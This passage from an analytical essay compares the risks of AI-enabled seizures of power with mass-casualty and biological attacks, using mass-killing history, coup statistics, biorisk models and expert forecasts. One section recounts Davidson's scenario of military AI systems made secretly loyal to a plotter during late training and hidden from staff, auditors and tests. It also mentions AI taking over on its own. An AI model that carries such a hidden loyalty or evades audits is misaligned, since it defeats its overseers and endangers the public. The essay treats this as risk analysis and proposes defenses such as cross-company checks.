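Rummel's two late additions come to 88 million deaths, more than the cautious total of 84 million. These totals depend too much on one person's judgement to allow precise comparisons. Critics such as the historian Tomislav Dulić also objected that Rummel combined published estimates without weighing their reliability. Rummel's figure for Stalin, repeated in *The 20th century's Bloodiest "Megamurderers" according to Prof. R.J. Rummel* (2018), is over 42 million. Most historians who have used the Soviet archives arrive at between 6 and 20 million,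 depending largely on how many famine deaths they include.

The famines complicate every count, because a government can cause one through recklessness as well as deliberately. Terrorism databases, by contrast, include almost no indirect deaths. Even by the lowest of these totals, governments killed far more people than terrorists did.

### How many seizures of power led to mass killing

These totals include killing by governments that came to power lawfully as well as by those that seized it. To compare seizures of power with attacks, we need to know how many seizures led to mass killing.

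Jay Ulfelder and Benjamin Valentino (2008) define a state-sponsored mass killing as an episode in which state agents deliberately kill at least 1,000 noncombatants from a discrete group. This definition is widely used, but Butcher, Goldsmith and colleagues (2020), in *Introducing the Targeted Mass Killing Dataset*, object that some of the resulting episodes last for decades (Haiti's runs from 1958 to 1986) and that the compilers have not documented their decisions. Their own dataset starts at 25 deaths a year and requires evidence that the killers meant to destroy or terrorise a particular group. It lists 201 episodes between 1946 and 2017, including some by rebels. The 25-death threshold helps researchers study how violence escalates, but it is far too low for mass death, so the older definition suits this comparison better.

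Mass killings by that standard are rare. *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024), from the Early Warning Project of the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College, reports that a new one begins in about 1.4 per cent of countries each year. The project uses a similar threshold and includes killings by rebels.

By a rough estimate, at most about one in six successful coups led to mass killing within a year. No source gives this share directly, so the estimate combines three. *One for All*, a study of insurgent groups, counts ninety state-led mass killings between 1955 and 2005. *Triggers for Mass Killing* (Valentino 2016) examined the 32 that began between 1990 and 2013 and found that in 44 per cent of cases the country had acquired a new leader within the previous year. If that share also held in earlier decades, about 40 of the ninety killings followed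 a change of leader. Powell and Thyne counted 227 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, so the share would be about one in six if all 40 new leaders had come to power in coups, and lower if some had not.

The true share is probably much lower. Valentino names a new leader as the main trigger in six cases, but only one of those leaders, in Haiti in 1991, took power in an ordinary coup. In the other five, rebels had won wars in Chad, Congo-Brazzaville and (twice) Afghanistan, and extremists took over in Rwanda after the president's assassination. Mass killing also followed the Egyptian coup of 2013, and arguably coups in Algeria and Georgia in early 1992. That makes at most four of the 32. Applying the same share to the ninety killings gives about eleven, or one for every twenty successful coups. Clear examples from before 1990 include Idi Amin's coup in Uganda in 1971 and the Argentine junta's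 in 1976.

A coup is still a serious warning at a rate of one in twenty to one in six. *Triggers of State-Led Mass Killing* tested seven kinds of event and found that successful coups and heavy battlefield losses by the government were the most consistent triggers, while protests generally were not. Valentino found that protests preceded many mass killings but were also common in years when no killing followed.

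The risk of mass killing depends heavily on the country. About two-thirds of new mass killings happen in the 30 countries ranked highest by the Early Warning Project's model, which implies a risk of about 5 per cent a year in each. Valentino found that new leaders were 2.2 times as common in the year before a mass killing as in a sample of other high-risk years. A new leader would therefore raise the risk in such a country to about 11 per cent, though this figure is very rough because the sample had only ten country-years.

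Of the seven countries with clear-cut successful coups between 2020 and 2023, all except Gabon are in the top twenty of the Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing*, which covers 2025 and 2026. This evidence is partly circular, because the project's model uses recent coup attempts to predict risk. But Myanmar's army has killed thousands of civilians since it took power in 2021, and the two generals who led Sudan's coup that year went to war with each other in 2023. Both countries had suffered mass killings before these coups, so the coups can't fully explain the later violence.

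### Self-coups, backsliding and threatened rulers

The evidence on self-coups is thinner. Two of Valentino's 32 cases began soon after an elected president broke constitutional rules. Boris Yeltsin dissolved the Russian parliament by force in 1993, and the killing in Chechnya began 14 months later. Laurent Gbagbo of Côte d'Ivoire refused to leave office after losing the 2010 election, and his forces attacked protesters. At the rate Chin and Wright found before the latest decade, elected leaders would have attempted about ten self-coups in those 24 years. Two out of ten would be a high proportion, but the numbers are too small for a reliable rate, and Yeltsin might well have invaded Chechnya even if he had not dissolved parliament.

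Gradual backsliding usually stops far short of mass killing, as in Orbán's Hungary, but there are exceptions. Francisco Macías won Equatorial Guinea's first presidential election in 1968 and then removed every check on his power. Within about six years, over two-thirds of the legislators who had sat in 1968 had vanished, according to Tufts University's *Equatorial Guinea*, and his purges sometimes extended to a victim's whole village. Hitler also came to office legally and dismantled a democracy from inside. A list of backsliding episodes that included Germany in 1933 would have a very high average death toll, whatever happened in the other cases.

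Research on institutions suggests that backsliding raises the risk of mass killing even when none follows soon. *From Repression to Genocide* reports that limits on executive power are particularly effective at reducing mass killing, and backsliding leaders remove those limits. *Development, Democracy, and Mass Killings* (Easterly 2006) found that massacres between 1820 and 1998 were less likely at very high levels of democracy. It found no steady relationship below that level, so a decline from a flawed democracy to a mild autocracy may change the risk very little.

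Rulers have committed mass killings more often to keep power than to gain it. Anderton and Brauer describe a study by Barbara Harff in which 35 of the 126 state failures between 1955 and 1997 (crises such as civil war or the collapse of a regime) led to genocide. Perkoski and Chenoweth (2017) found mass killing in just under half of major popular uprisings. Both proportions are well above the estimate for coups.

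A failed coup can also be deadly. In Indonesia in 1965, the army blamed the Communist Party for an attempted coup, and soldiers and civilian militias killed perhaps half a million people. *On Mass Killings Generally and Consolidative Mass Killings Specifically* (Karas, 2022) compares these killings with those in Burundi in 1972 and Ethiopia in 1977. In each country, mass political movements threatened a small, closely connected elite that controlled the army and much of the economy. Members of the elite had few sources of wealth or safety outside the state, so they would have lost nearly everything if they lost power.

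These proportions are hard to apply to a ruler whose AI systems do the work of soldiers and police. Such a ruler might be so secure that the usual reasons for mass killing would disappear. But if the ruler wanted to kill for another reason, such as ideology, no parliament, court or reluctant officer could stop them.

### The Khmer Rouge and other extreme cases

A few regimes caused most of the deaths. Rummel attributes 128 million of his original 169 million deaths, or 76 per cent, to four regimes: the Soviet Union, Communist China, Nazi Germany and Nationalist China. Historians most dispute his Soviet figure of 62 million. If it were 20 million, the four regimes would still account for about two-thirds of the reduced total.

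The Khmer Rouge, a communist guerrilla movement led by Pol Pot, killed fewer people than any of these regimes but a larger share of its own population. It captured Phnom Penh, the Cambodian capital, in April 1975 after five years of civil war. Its soldiers emptied the cities and forced people to work on the land. They executed former officials and soldiers, educated people and members of ethnic minorities, while hunger, disease and overwork killed many others. About 1.9 million of nearly eight million Cambodians had died by January 1979, when a Vietnamese invasion ended the regime. That is an average of about 1,400 deaths a day. At that rate, the regime's death toll would have matched that of all terrorism since 1970 in nine months.

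One such regime can dominate an average. If we add the Khmer Rouge's victory to the 245 successful coups since 1950 and assume that those coups killed nobody, the average is still about 7,700 deaths per seizure of power. The average terrorist attack kills about two people. Seizures of power would therefore appear thousands of times deadlier than attacks on average, even though typical cases would differ little.

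Cambodia also shows how easily a count of coups can miss the worst outcomes. Powell and Thyne exclude rebel offensives, so their list omits the Khmer Rouge's victory. General Lon Nol's bloodless coup against the head of state, Prince Norodom Sihanouk, in 1970 helped start the war that brought Pol Pot to power. A study that followed each coup for a year would not connect that coup with the deaths after 1975.

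*Genocidal Consolidation* (2020) argues that leaders use mass violence to weaken rivals within the regime whom they cannot attack directly. A campaign against an outside group lets a leader put loyal people in charge of local government and security forces, and then purge the rivals who had relied on them. In roughly 40 per cent of episodes of mass violence, including those in Cambodia and Rwanda, the victims lived in areas that the killers already controlled, so the violence can't have been meant to deprive guerrillas of support. The *Genocidal Consolidation Web Appendix* describes how the Khmer Rouge leadership moved people into areas run by rivals and kept widening the groups it treated as enemies. Historians often explain the killings in Cambodia by the Khmer Rouge's ideology. The two explanations are compatible, because a belief that enemies are everywhere is useful to a leader who wants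 to purge colleagues.

Rummel thought that concentrated power was the main cause of mass killing. *State-Sponsored Mass Murder* tested this and found that political upheaval, especially civil war, was a better predictor than concentration of power. Karas's table gives some support to both views. Most of the leaders in it were new to power when the killing began, and Pol Pot started almost at once. But Hitler, Stalin and Mao had each ruled for eight to eleven years before their largest killings. Upheaval may explain when most mass killings start, while the largest also required a ruler with firm control of a powerful state. The largest killings are the closer comparison for the worst AI scenarios, and there are only a handful of them.

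### Terrorism deaths and contagious weapons

The deadliest single attacks account for a much smaller share of terrorism deaths than the deadliest single regimes do of deaths by governments. September 11 accounts for under 1 per cent of the 380,000 terrorism deaths. Between 1970 and 2019, 149 attacks killed more than 100 people each. If they killed 200 people each on average, they would account for about 8 per cent. Most victims died in the many thousands of smaller attacks.

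However, it is fairer to compare regimes with terrorist organisations than with single attacks, because regimes last for years and attacks only for hours. Four groups caused about 70 per cent of terrorism deaths in 2025, and Rummel attributes a similar share of his total to four governments. But even the Islamic State at its strongest killed far fewer people than the worst governments.

Past attacks provide no useful upper limit on how many people a contagious weapon could kill. CBRN weapons have killed 546 people in attacks since 1990 for which the death toll is known, and none of those attacks started an epidemic. Natural disease provides better evidence of the possible scale. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed perhaps 50 million people, about 130 times as many as terrorists have killed since 1970. An engineered pathogen might be more or less dangerous than the 1918 virus, or might fail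 to spread at all, as Aum Shinrikyo's attempts suggest.

By the cautious count, governments have caused 84 million deaths since 1900, or about 740,000 a year. An attack that killed 50 million people would match that average if its chance were about 1.5 per cent a year, or one in 70. The three cases since 1970 average only about 65,000 deaths a year, which a chance of one in 800 a year would match. Those three cases leave out many others, so the matching chance for recent decades is somewhere between one in 800 and one in 70 a year.

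Nobody can estimate the actual probability from the historical record, because no private group has had a weapon of this kind. If AI made one available to many people, a risk of one in 800 a year would not seem far-fetched, and bioterrorism could then rank above killing by governments on deaths alone. But a ruler with unmatched AI could also kill more people than any past government, and there is no historical death toll for either event.

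### How long seized power lasted

Death counts leave out what many writers on power concentration worry about most, that people might lose the ability to govern themselves for a very long time. In the past, people have usually lost that ability for years or decades. The political scientist Barbara Geddes calculated in 1999 that military regimes since the Second World War had survived for about 9 years on average, regimes built around one person for about 15, and single-party regimes for about 23. Coups usually produce military regimes or regimes built around one person. Since the Cold War ended, more coups against dictators have led to competitive elections within a few years, although a new dictatorship is still the most common result.

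How long a regime lasted is only loosely related to how many people it killed. The Khmer Rouge ruled for less than four years, while Gnassingbé Eyadéma ruled Togo from his 1967 coup until his death in 2005, when the army installed his son. Eyadéma's security forces killed opponents, but far fewer people than the regimes described above, so a ranking based on deaths would give his 38-year rule little weight.

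Whether they should count depends on one's values. Togo had about 3.6 million people on average under Eyadéma, so his rule amounted to some 135 million person-years without self-government. Suppose that living under a dictator makes a year of life 1 per cent worse and that a typical killing takes 40 years of life from the victim. Eyadéma's rule would then be as bad as about 34,000 deaths. At 10 per cent it would be as bad as 340,000, almost as many as terrorists have killed worldwide since 1970. Someone who did not value self-government for its own sake would count only the killings, torture and poverty.

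This judgement matters more the longer seized power lasts, and AI might remove what ended it in the past. Eyadéma's personal rule ended with his death. Foreign armies removed Hitler, Amin and Pol Pot, and officers have overthrown many other dictators. A ruler with loyal machines would have less to fear from officers, and one who dominated every other country would have no foreign army to fear. AI systems could also keep enforcing the ruler's wishes after the ruler died. How long past regimes survived may therefore be a poor guide to how long such a regime would last, just as the death tolls of past attacks are a poor guide to that of an engineered pandemic.

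Governments have killed many more people than terrorists have, and a few regimes did most of the killing. If only deaths count, there is little reason to fear a typical coup more than a large terrorist attack, and a contagious weapon might rank above both. To treat a bloodless, permanent dictatorship as a catastrophe comparable to a plague, one must also believe that self-government is very valuable in itself.

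## Models and forecasts that combine numbers, motive and means

A rare motive can be dangerous if enough people have the means to act on it, and a common one can be harmless if almost nobody does. Comparing power-seeking rulers with would-be mass killers therefore takes a multiplication:

expected attempts per year = people with access × share with the motive × yearly chance that such a person acts

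Multiplying this by the chance that an attempt succeeds gives the expected number of successful events a year, written λ (lambda). Multiplying λ by the harm of a typical success gives the expected harm a year, the quantity a ranking should compare. The formula adds no evidence, but it shows which factor two people disagree about.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 200 rulers have access to AI that could help them seize power, and that each has a 2 per cent chance of trying in a given year. Suppose also that all 8 billion people have access to AI that could help them cause mass death, that one person in 100 million is willing, and that each willing person has a 5 per cent chance of acting in a given year. Each group would then make an average of four attempts a year.

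Now suppose the developers restrict access. Ten insiders can use the AI that could help them seize power, and one million screened users can use the AI that could help them kill.

| Group | People with access | Yearly chance per person | Expected attempts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulers | 200 | 2% | 4 |
| Everyone | 8 billion | 1 in 2 billion | 4 |
| Insiders | 10 | 2% | 0.2 |
| Screened users | 1 million | 1 in 2 billion | 0.0005 |

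Attempts to seize power are now 400 times as common as attempts at mass killing, though nobody's motives have changed. The restriction cut the number of possible killers by a factor of 8,000 and the number of possible rulers by a factor of only 20. It would take 400 million users to make the last two rows equal. If someone stole the model and published it, the second row would apply again almost immediately.

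The 2 per cent is close to the recent rate of self-coup attempts by elected leaders, but the ten insiders might include company executives, for whom there is no comparable record. There could plausibly be as few as ten insiders, because in Forethought's extreme case one person commands millions of superintelligent systems.

Restricting access would also change the other factors. Good screening would remove some of the willing killers, so the last row may be too high. The insiders would probably be more likely to succeed, because nobody outside the group would have an equally capable system to resist them with. Both changes support the view that power concentration is the greater risk when access is narrow. When everyone has access, the comparison depends on the share of people who are willing killers, which nobody has measured.

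### From a yearly rate to a probability

If successful events happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of none in *t* years is e^(−λ*t*), where e is about 2.718. The chance of at least one is therefore

1 − e^(−λ*t*).

If one attempt in ten succeeds, the insiders in the example would have a λ of 0.02 and a 45 per cent chance of at least one successful seizure of power in 30 years. The screened users would have a λ of 0.00005 and a chance of about 0.15 per cent over the same period. With open access, either group would have a λ of 0.4 and a chance of 33 per cent in the first year and 98 per cent within ten years.

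Mass killings are not independent, because attackers copy one another. Suppose that attacks average one a decade but come in clusters of five. There would be one cluster every 50 years on average, and the chance of at least one attack in a given decade would be 18 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if attacks were independent. The expected number of deaths would be the same in both cases.

Applying a small average yearly rate over decades can also exaggerate the danger when the main doubt is whether the event is possible at all. If there is a 10 per cent chance that λ is 0.1 and a 90 per cent chance that it is zero, perhaps because the attack is impossible for a reason nobody has discovered, the average λ is 0.01. The formula would turn that average into a 26 per cent chance of an attack over 30 years. The correct figure is 9.5 per cent, because there is a 90 per cent chance that no attack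 would ever happen.

### How much a quiet record can rule out

The *rule of three*, the rule of thumb that earlier sections used for events that have never happened, comes from the same formula. If the true rate is *r* per trial, the chance of seeing no events in *n* trials is about e^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3, which gives the limit of 3/*n*.

The rule sets only a weak limit on how often a new technology will be misused. Suppose a million people have had some dangerous capability for *T* years and none has used it. They have accumulated a million times *T* person-years, so the rate per person is below 3 divided by that number. Multiplying by a million people gives a limit of 3/*T* on the group's yearly total, whatever the group's size. One year without an attempt therefore rules out an average of more than three attempts a year, and ten such years rule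 out more than 0.3 a year. Showing that the average was below one per century would take 300 years without an attempt.

Widening access makes the problem worse. If the group grew from one million to 100 million after ten years without an attempt, the limit would rise from 0.3 to 30 attempts a year. The rule gives no limit at all for a ruler with an army made up entirely of machines, because none has existed yet and the record is zero years long.

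### Weak actors, strong actors and the number of steps

The analysis so far has treated every actor as equally likely to succeed, which is unrealistic because a state laboratory can do things that a lone attacker cannot. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) modeled whether the many weak actors or the few strong ones pose the greater biological risk.

They treat a biological attack as a chain of *N* steps from intention to event, and the actor has to succeed at every step. The chance of success at each step follows an S-shaped curve. It is close to zero for actors with few resources, rises steeply over a middle range and approaches certainty for those with the most. The steps are independent, so the chance of completing the chain is the product of the chances at each step. Resources follow a power law, so there are very many weak actors and very few strong ones.

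A simplified version with invented numbers has a million weak actors, who succeed at each step 10 per cent of the time, and 100 strong actors, who succeed 90 per cent of the time. Each actor tries once.

| Steps in the chain | Successes by weak actors | Successes by strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 90 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 73 |
| 4 | 100 | 66 |
| 5 | 10 | 59 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 43 |

Each extra step removes nine-tenths of the remaining weak actors but only one-tenth of the strong ones. Weak actors account for most successes when the chain has four steps, but strong actors do when it has five. Sandberg and Nelson reach the same conclusion with their smooth curves. If a biological event occurred, a powerful actor would probably be responsible, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But weak actors can quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps falls.

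AI could shift the balance without removing any steps. If coaching doubled the weak actors' chance of passing each of five steps, from 10 to 20 per cent, the gains would multiply and their successes would rise 32-fold, from 10 to 320.

The model identifies which kind of actor would be the likely culprit but does not estimate how likely an event is. The simplified version also assumes that every actor tries, although states have usually avoided releasing contagious weapons that could reach their own people. If only one strong actor in 100 were willing, weak actors would still be the more likely culprits at five steps.

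Montague, in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, objects to Sandberg and Nelson's paper on the grounds that one step is vastly harder than the others. He wrongly says that they attribute most of the danger to weak actors. In their abstract, they name powerful actors as the likely culprits unless the chain of steps is short. He also disagrees with them less than he suggests, because his argument applies their finding that when steps are unequal, the hardest one mainly limits an actor.

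Montague thinks the hard step is finding out whether a new organism will spread, which he considers tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps. A virus's spread depends on how people behave and on a host thousands of times more complex than the virus, so its designer can't calculate from its genes how it will travel through a population. Laboratories don't help much, because they are built to exclude the disorder of the outside world, and caged animals are a poor guide to how a virus would spread among people in cities. He adds that superintelligent AI would not remove the difficulty because it would still lack the necessary data, just as no amount of mathematical skill can solve *Y* = *X* + 7 without another equation.

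He concludes from this that only a well-resourced organisation deliberately trying to do harm could cause a global biological catastrophe. He wants governments to put less effort into restricting access to biotechnology and more into detecting large secret programmes.

Montague's estimate of the difficulty is a judgement rather than a measurement, but his reasoning is strong for new organisms. It is weaker for known diseases, which are already known to spread. Montague answers that doctors would recognise a known disease and would often have vaccines and treatments, so the authorities would have a better chance of containing it. Containment might prevent a global catastrophe and still leave millions dead. His argument therefore lowers the probability of the worst attacks by individuals much more than the probability of a serious epidemic.

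Cassidy Nelson, who co-wrote the chain model, has since criticised a fixation on the "lone wolf virus terrorist". In an article quoted in Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, she and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, argue that this fixation has left threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

### The strongest actor and the most numerous

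The arithmetic supports Amodei's view that large actors are the ones to fear for seizures of power, and small actors for destruction. The risk of destruction grows with the number of people who could cause it. If a million people each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of releasing a plague this year, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them will. The risk of a seizure of power doesn't grow in the same way, because people seeking power obstruct one another. A million people who each have a millionth of the strength needed to rule a country will not rule it unless they combine.

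However, Sandberg and Nelson's model implies that the number of actors determines the risk of destruction only when the chain of steps is short. A long chain, or Montague's single hard step, would make the strongest actors the main danger in both cases. The claim about small actors therefore depends on a forecast that AI will make every difficult step much easier. Amodei makes that forecast, writing that, without safeguards, models may be close to guiding someone with a general science degree through the whole process.

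We can also use the formula to check his claim that even an extremely rare motive is a serious risk across millions of people and several years. Suppose that 100 million people have the means, one attempt in ten succeeds, and a "serious risk" is a 10 per cent chance of a successful attack within five years. Then λ has to be about 0.021, which requires one person in 475 million to try each year. The estimate in an earlier section was that between one adult in 200 million and one in 20 million attempts an indiscriminate massacre each year, so between 4 and 42 per cent of these attackers would have to choose a pathogen. His claim is easy to believe if the required share is 4 per cent, but doubtful if it is 42 per cent, since many of these attackers seem to prefer familiar weapons.

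The claim about power needs a different qualification, because a group can take over a country without being the strongest actor in it. The ten soldiers who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana won because the rest of the army did not resist. Davidson told AXRP that, similarly, if 10 per cent of military AI systems were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the 10 per cent would be enough. He thought the employees best placed to insert such a loyalty would be those who carry out the last stages of a model's training. The person to worry about may therefore be on a small team inside a powerful organisation, and the number of people on such teams affects the risk.

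According to Davidson, a company that wanted to seize power would have to hide the loyalty from its own staff, from outside auditors and from tests that someone might invent years later. It would then have to extend its control to hundreds of specialised military systems while contractors and officers looked for flaws. A president could act openly and claim a legitimate reason for each measure. In the chain model, the president has fewer secret steps to complete, although Davidson saw arguments on both sides about which kind of coup was more likely.

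Defenders can deliberately add steps that a plot must complete to succeed. Davidson suggests having two companies check each other's models for hidden loyalties, or letting one company's system control a robot while another's can shut it down. If each company independently had a 10 per cent chance of having a secret loyalty, both would have one in only 1 per cent of cases, and the plot would still require both loyalties to be to the same people.

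### Estimates of biological risk

Forecasts of unprecedented attacks have a poor reputation. In a report for GovAI, Luca Righetti notes that experts using similar models of nuclear terrorism have reached vastly different conclusions. He also cites a 2005 survey, named after the US senator Richard Lugar, in which experts put the chance of a CBRN attack in the next five years at 50 per cent. Whether such an attack happened depends on whether the chlorine bombs that al-Qaeda in Iraq used in 2006 and 2007 count, so a useful forecast has to define the event more precisely.

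Righetti's model covers only epidemics that an individual or a very small group starts with an engineered virus. He multiplies six quantities, which are close to the factors in the formula above: the number of people in each of three groups, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share whom the authorities or other obstacles would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic (about 20 per cent), and the number of deaths if it does (a central estimate of 2.5 million).

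| | Biologists with doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus now | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could make one with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would try each year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Would try with AI, per million | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The rows for AI describe a hypothetical system that, in a controlled trial, would enable an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. The system would also help produce attack plans that a panel of experts judged satisfactory. Righetti assumes that nobody has added further safeguards.

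Because each quantity is uncertain, he ran simulations that drew each value from a range. The number of people who could carry out an attack rose from about 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.15 per cent (with a 90 per cent range of 0.02 to 1.4) to about 1 per cent (0.15 to 13). Expected deaths rose from 2,000 a year to 14,000. If AI also helped people find new viruses that could cause an epidemic, expected deaths would be 50,000 a year.

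Six experts and five *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests, reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. Their median chance was 0.1 per cent a year now, with 2,000 expected deaths, and 0.6 per cent a year with AI, with 8,000 expected deaths. They had seen Righetti's model, so their agreement is weaker support than eleven separate studies would be.

In Righetti's model, the number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk rises only about sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups he considers less likely to try. He assumes that a capable biologist with a doctorate is now ten times as likely as a capable science graduate to make a virus for an attack, and would be five times as likely once AI is available. Amodei instead expects skilled people to be less willing than others. If the newly capable people were as willing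 as Righetti's biologists, the risk with AI would be about 6 per cent a year instead of 1 per cent. The result therefore depends heavily on assumed willingness, which nobody has observed in the relevant people.

Righetti's rates look reasonable beside the few comparable records. His figure for biologists is roughly a third to a half of the rate at which airline pilots have deliberately crashed their aircraft. His figure for "others" with AI is one in 50 million a year. That is within the range for people who attempt a massacre by any method, so it may be too high. He also doubles the rate for the two less skilled groups when AI becomes available, which allows for the possibility that easier means will create some new attackers.

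*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* covers a wider set of causes. Researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters about the chance of any human-caused epidemic that killed at least 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives 2028 as the year in question.

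A later survey, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, tested whether people who were good at predicting the results of a laboratory trial had different views about this risk. Opinions still varied widely. The question had also broadened to include outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage, even if they killed fewer than 100,000 people.

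For much larger disasters, the estimates are lower and the disagreements greater. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave a median chance of 0.8 per cent that an engineered pathogen would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, while biosecurity experts gave 3 per cent. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the gap was widest for human extinction, which superforecasters put at 0.01 per cent and experts at 1 per cent. The participants had months to exchange arguments, so a hundredfold difference suggests that little evidence could settle the matter.

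Millett and Snyder-Beattie used three methods to estimate the risk of extinction. They first cited an informal survey at a 2008 conference, where the median answer was a 2 per cent chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100. They put little trust in the survey.

Their second method started from a risk assessment of research on dangerous viruses, which put the chance that an accident in the United States would cause a pandemic at 0.002 to 0.1 per cent a year. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to cover the rest of the world, which gave a 0.016 to 0.8 per cent chance of a pandemic each year. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to extinction, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary". That gives a yearly chance of extinction between 1.6 and 80 in 100 million.

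The third method extended a power law from past attacks. An earlier study of chemical and biological terrorism had found that attacks ten times larger were only about three times rarer. If that pattern held at every size, about 14 attacks in a million would kill more than 5 billion people. If there were one attack a year, and attacks that large had a 10 per cent chance of ending in extinction, the yearly risk of extinction would be 1.4 in a million. A similar calculation for wars gave 0.5 in a million, assuming that a new war starts every two years and that a tenth of the very largest are attributable to biological weapons.

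These numbers are extremely sensitive to the slope of the curve. For terrorism of all kinds, Clauset and Woodard found that attacks ten times larger were about 25 times rarer. Their slope would make the extinction estimate hundreds of millions of times smaller. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's slope may also be too shallow because their curve seems to describe injuries as well as deaths. Their example of an attack with over 1,000 casualties is Aum Shinrikyo's, which injured thousands but killed few. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the method "naive" and warn that all their estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. They also point out that historical data leave out the main source of future risk, technology that puts advanced weapons within reach of many more people.

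Under the third method, terrorists account for about three-quarters of the extinction risk and states for the rest. The biosecurity writer whose "vibes and heuristics" an earlier section mentioned gives a similar rough breakdown for biological catastrophe, with about 80 per cent of the risk coming from terrorists and other non-state actors, 15 per cent from state programmes and 5 per cent from accidents by well-meaning scientists. The writer attributes more than four-fifths of the state share to accidental or unauthorised releases rather than a ruler's decision to attack. The breakdown leaves out AI systems that act on their own goals.

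Neither set of proportions rests on evidence about who would attack, so the two don't independently confirm each other. If biological weapons caused a third of the largest wars instead of a tenth, Millett and Snyder-Beattie's shares for states and terrorists would be about equal. If Montague is right about the hardest step, almost all the catastrophic risk would come from states and other large organisations.

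### Estimates of seizures of power

Far fewer people have estimated the probability of an AI-enabled coup. Davidson told AXRP that he would guess 10 per cent for the United States, and called the figure "very made up". The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* gives the period as the next 30 years. Davidson thinks AI is about as likely to take over on its own.

He considers several of the necessary conditions fairly likely, including that very few companies will develop superintelligent AI and that their chief executives will want somewhat more power. He gives about a 40 per cent chance to each of two less likely steps, that someone decides to do something flagrant, such as building in a secret loyalty, and that the plan then works. Multiplying these gives 16 per cent, and the other conditions lower the estimate to around 10 per cent. He added that the figure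 should perhaps be higher, because a company and a president offer two separate routes. If each route had a 10 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 19 per cent.

Davidson did not derive the estimate from the number of past coups. He thinks the risk is higher in existing autocracies such as China and Russia, because their leaders have already completed at least half of the steps.

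Forecasts about democracy that do not mention AI are more common. *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US* (2025) collected several on 8 October 2025. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 25 per cent chance that the United States would not be a democracy by 2030, but only a 3 per cent chance that Donald Trump would be in power beyond 2028. They therefore saw most of the risk in something other than Trump refusing to leave office. According to the collection, many of these questions have imperfect rules for deciding the answer.

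The 25 per cent probability is equivalent to roughly 5 to 7 per cent a year. Good Authority published a statistical estimate for 2016 of under 1 in 3,000, more than 150 times lower. Events since 2016 and the definition of democracy explain part of the difference. But a crowd that follows the news and a model based on wealth and past stability can evidently give estimates too far apart to average.

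### Which figures are comparable

The table converts the main estimates into a chance per year. For forecasts that cover several decades, the yearly figure is only an average. The risk of an AI-enabled coup, for instance, would probably be low until the technology was ready and much higher soon afterwards.

| Estimate | Event | Chance per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Epidemic started by a lone attacker | 0.15%, or 1% with AI | Model with six quantities |
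| GovAI's reviewers | The same | 0.1%, or 0.6% with AI | Eleven people's judgement |
| *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* | Human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths | 0.3%, or 1.5% with AI | Median of 46 experts |
| *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* | Engineered pathogen kills a tenth of humanity | About 0.01% (superforecasters) or 0.04% (experts) | Tournament |
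| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | Extinction through bioterrorism | 0.00014% | Extended power law |
| Davidson, on AXRP | AI-enabled coup in the United States | About 0.35% | One person's judgement |
| Metaculus users | United States stops being a democracy | 5–7% | Crowd forecast |

The first three rows are reasonably comparable because Righetti's range for deaths in an epidemic starts at 100,000, so the events are of similar size, and each row gives one figure for the present and another for much more capable AI. Together, they imply that lone attackers account for a third to a half of the risk of a human-caused epidemic now, and for 40 to 70 per cent once AI is more capable. The rest would come from groups, states and accidents. These shares are very approximate because the forecasters did not all imagine the same AI systems.

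The superforecasters' 0.01 per cent chance of extinction by 2100 is about 1.3 in a million a year, almost the same as Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figure (see the fourth and fifth rows). This is probably a coincidence, given how much Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figure depends on the slope.

The biological estimates cannot be compared directly with the estimates for seizures of power. Davidson's figure covers one country and includes his uncertainty about whether AI will become capable enough. Righetti's higher figure covers the whole world and assumes a particular capability. Metaculus's figure includes gradual backsliding that needs no AI, so it cannot be compared with an estimate for attacks that AI makes possible.

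One recent survey comes closer to a fair comparison because the same people answered both kinds of question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts, made between 19 May and 10 June 2026, of harm caused by AI, losses from cybercrime, and the chance that any of the ten largest economies would slide into authoritarianism. For many questions, the panel gave separate answers for different rates of AI progress, and the gap between those answers gives some indication of how much risk rapid progress adds. The comparison is still imperfect, because authoritarianism in one large economy is much less extreme than one group controlling several, and harm caused by AI need not come from someone who wanted mass death.

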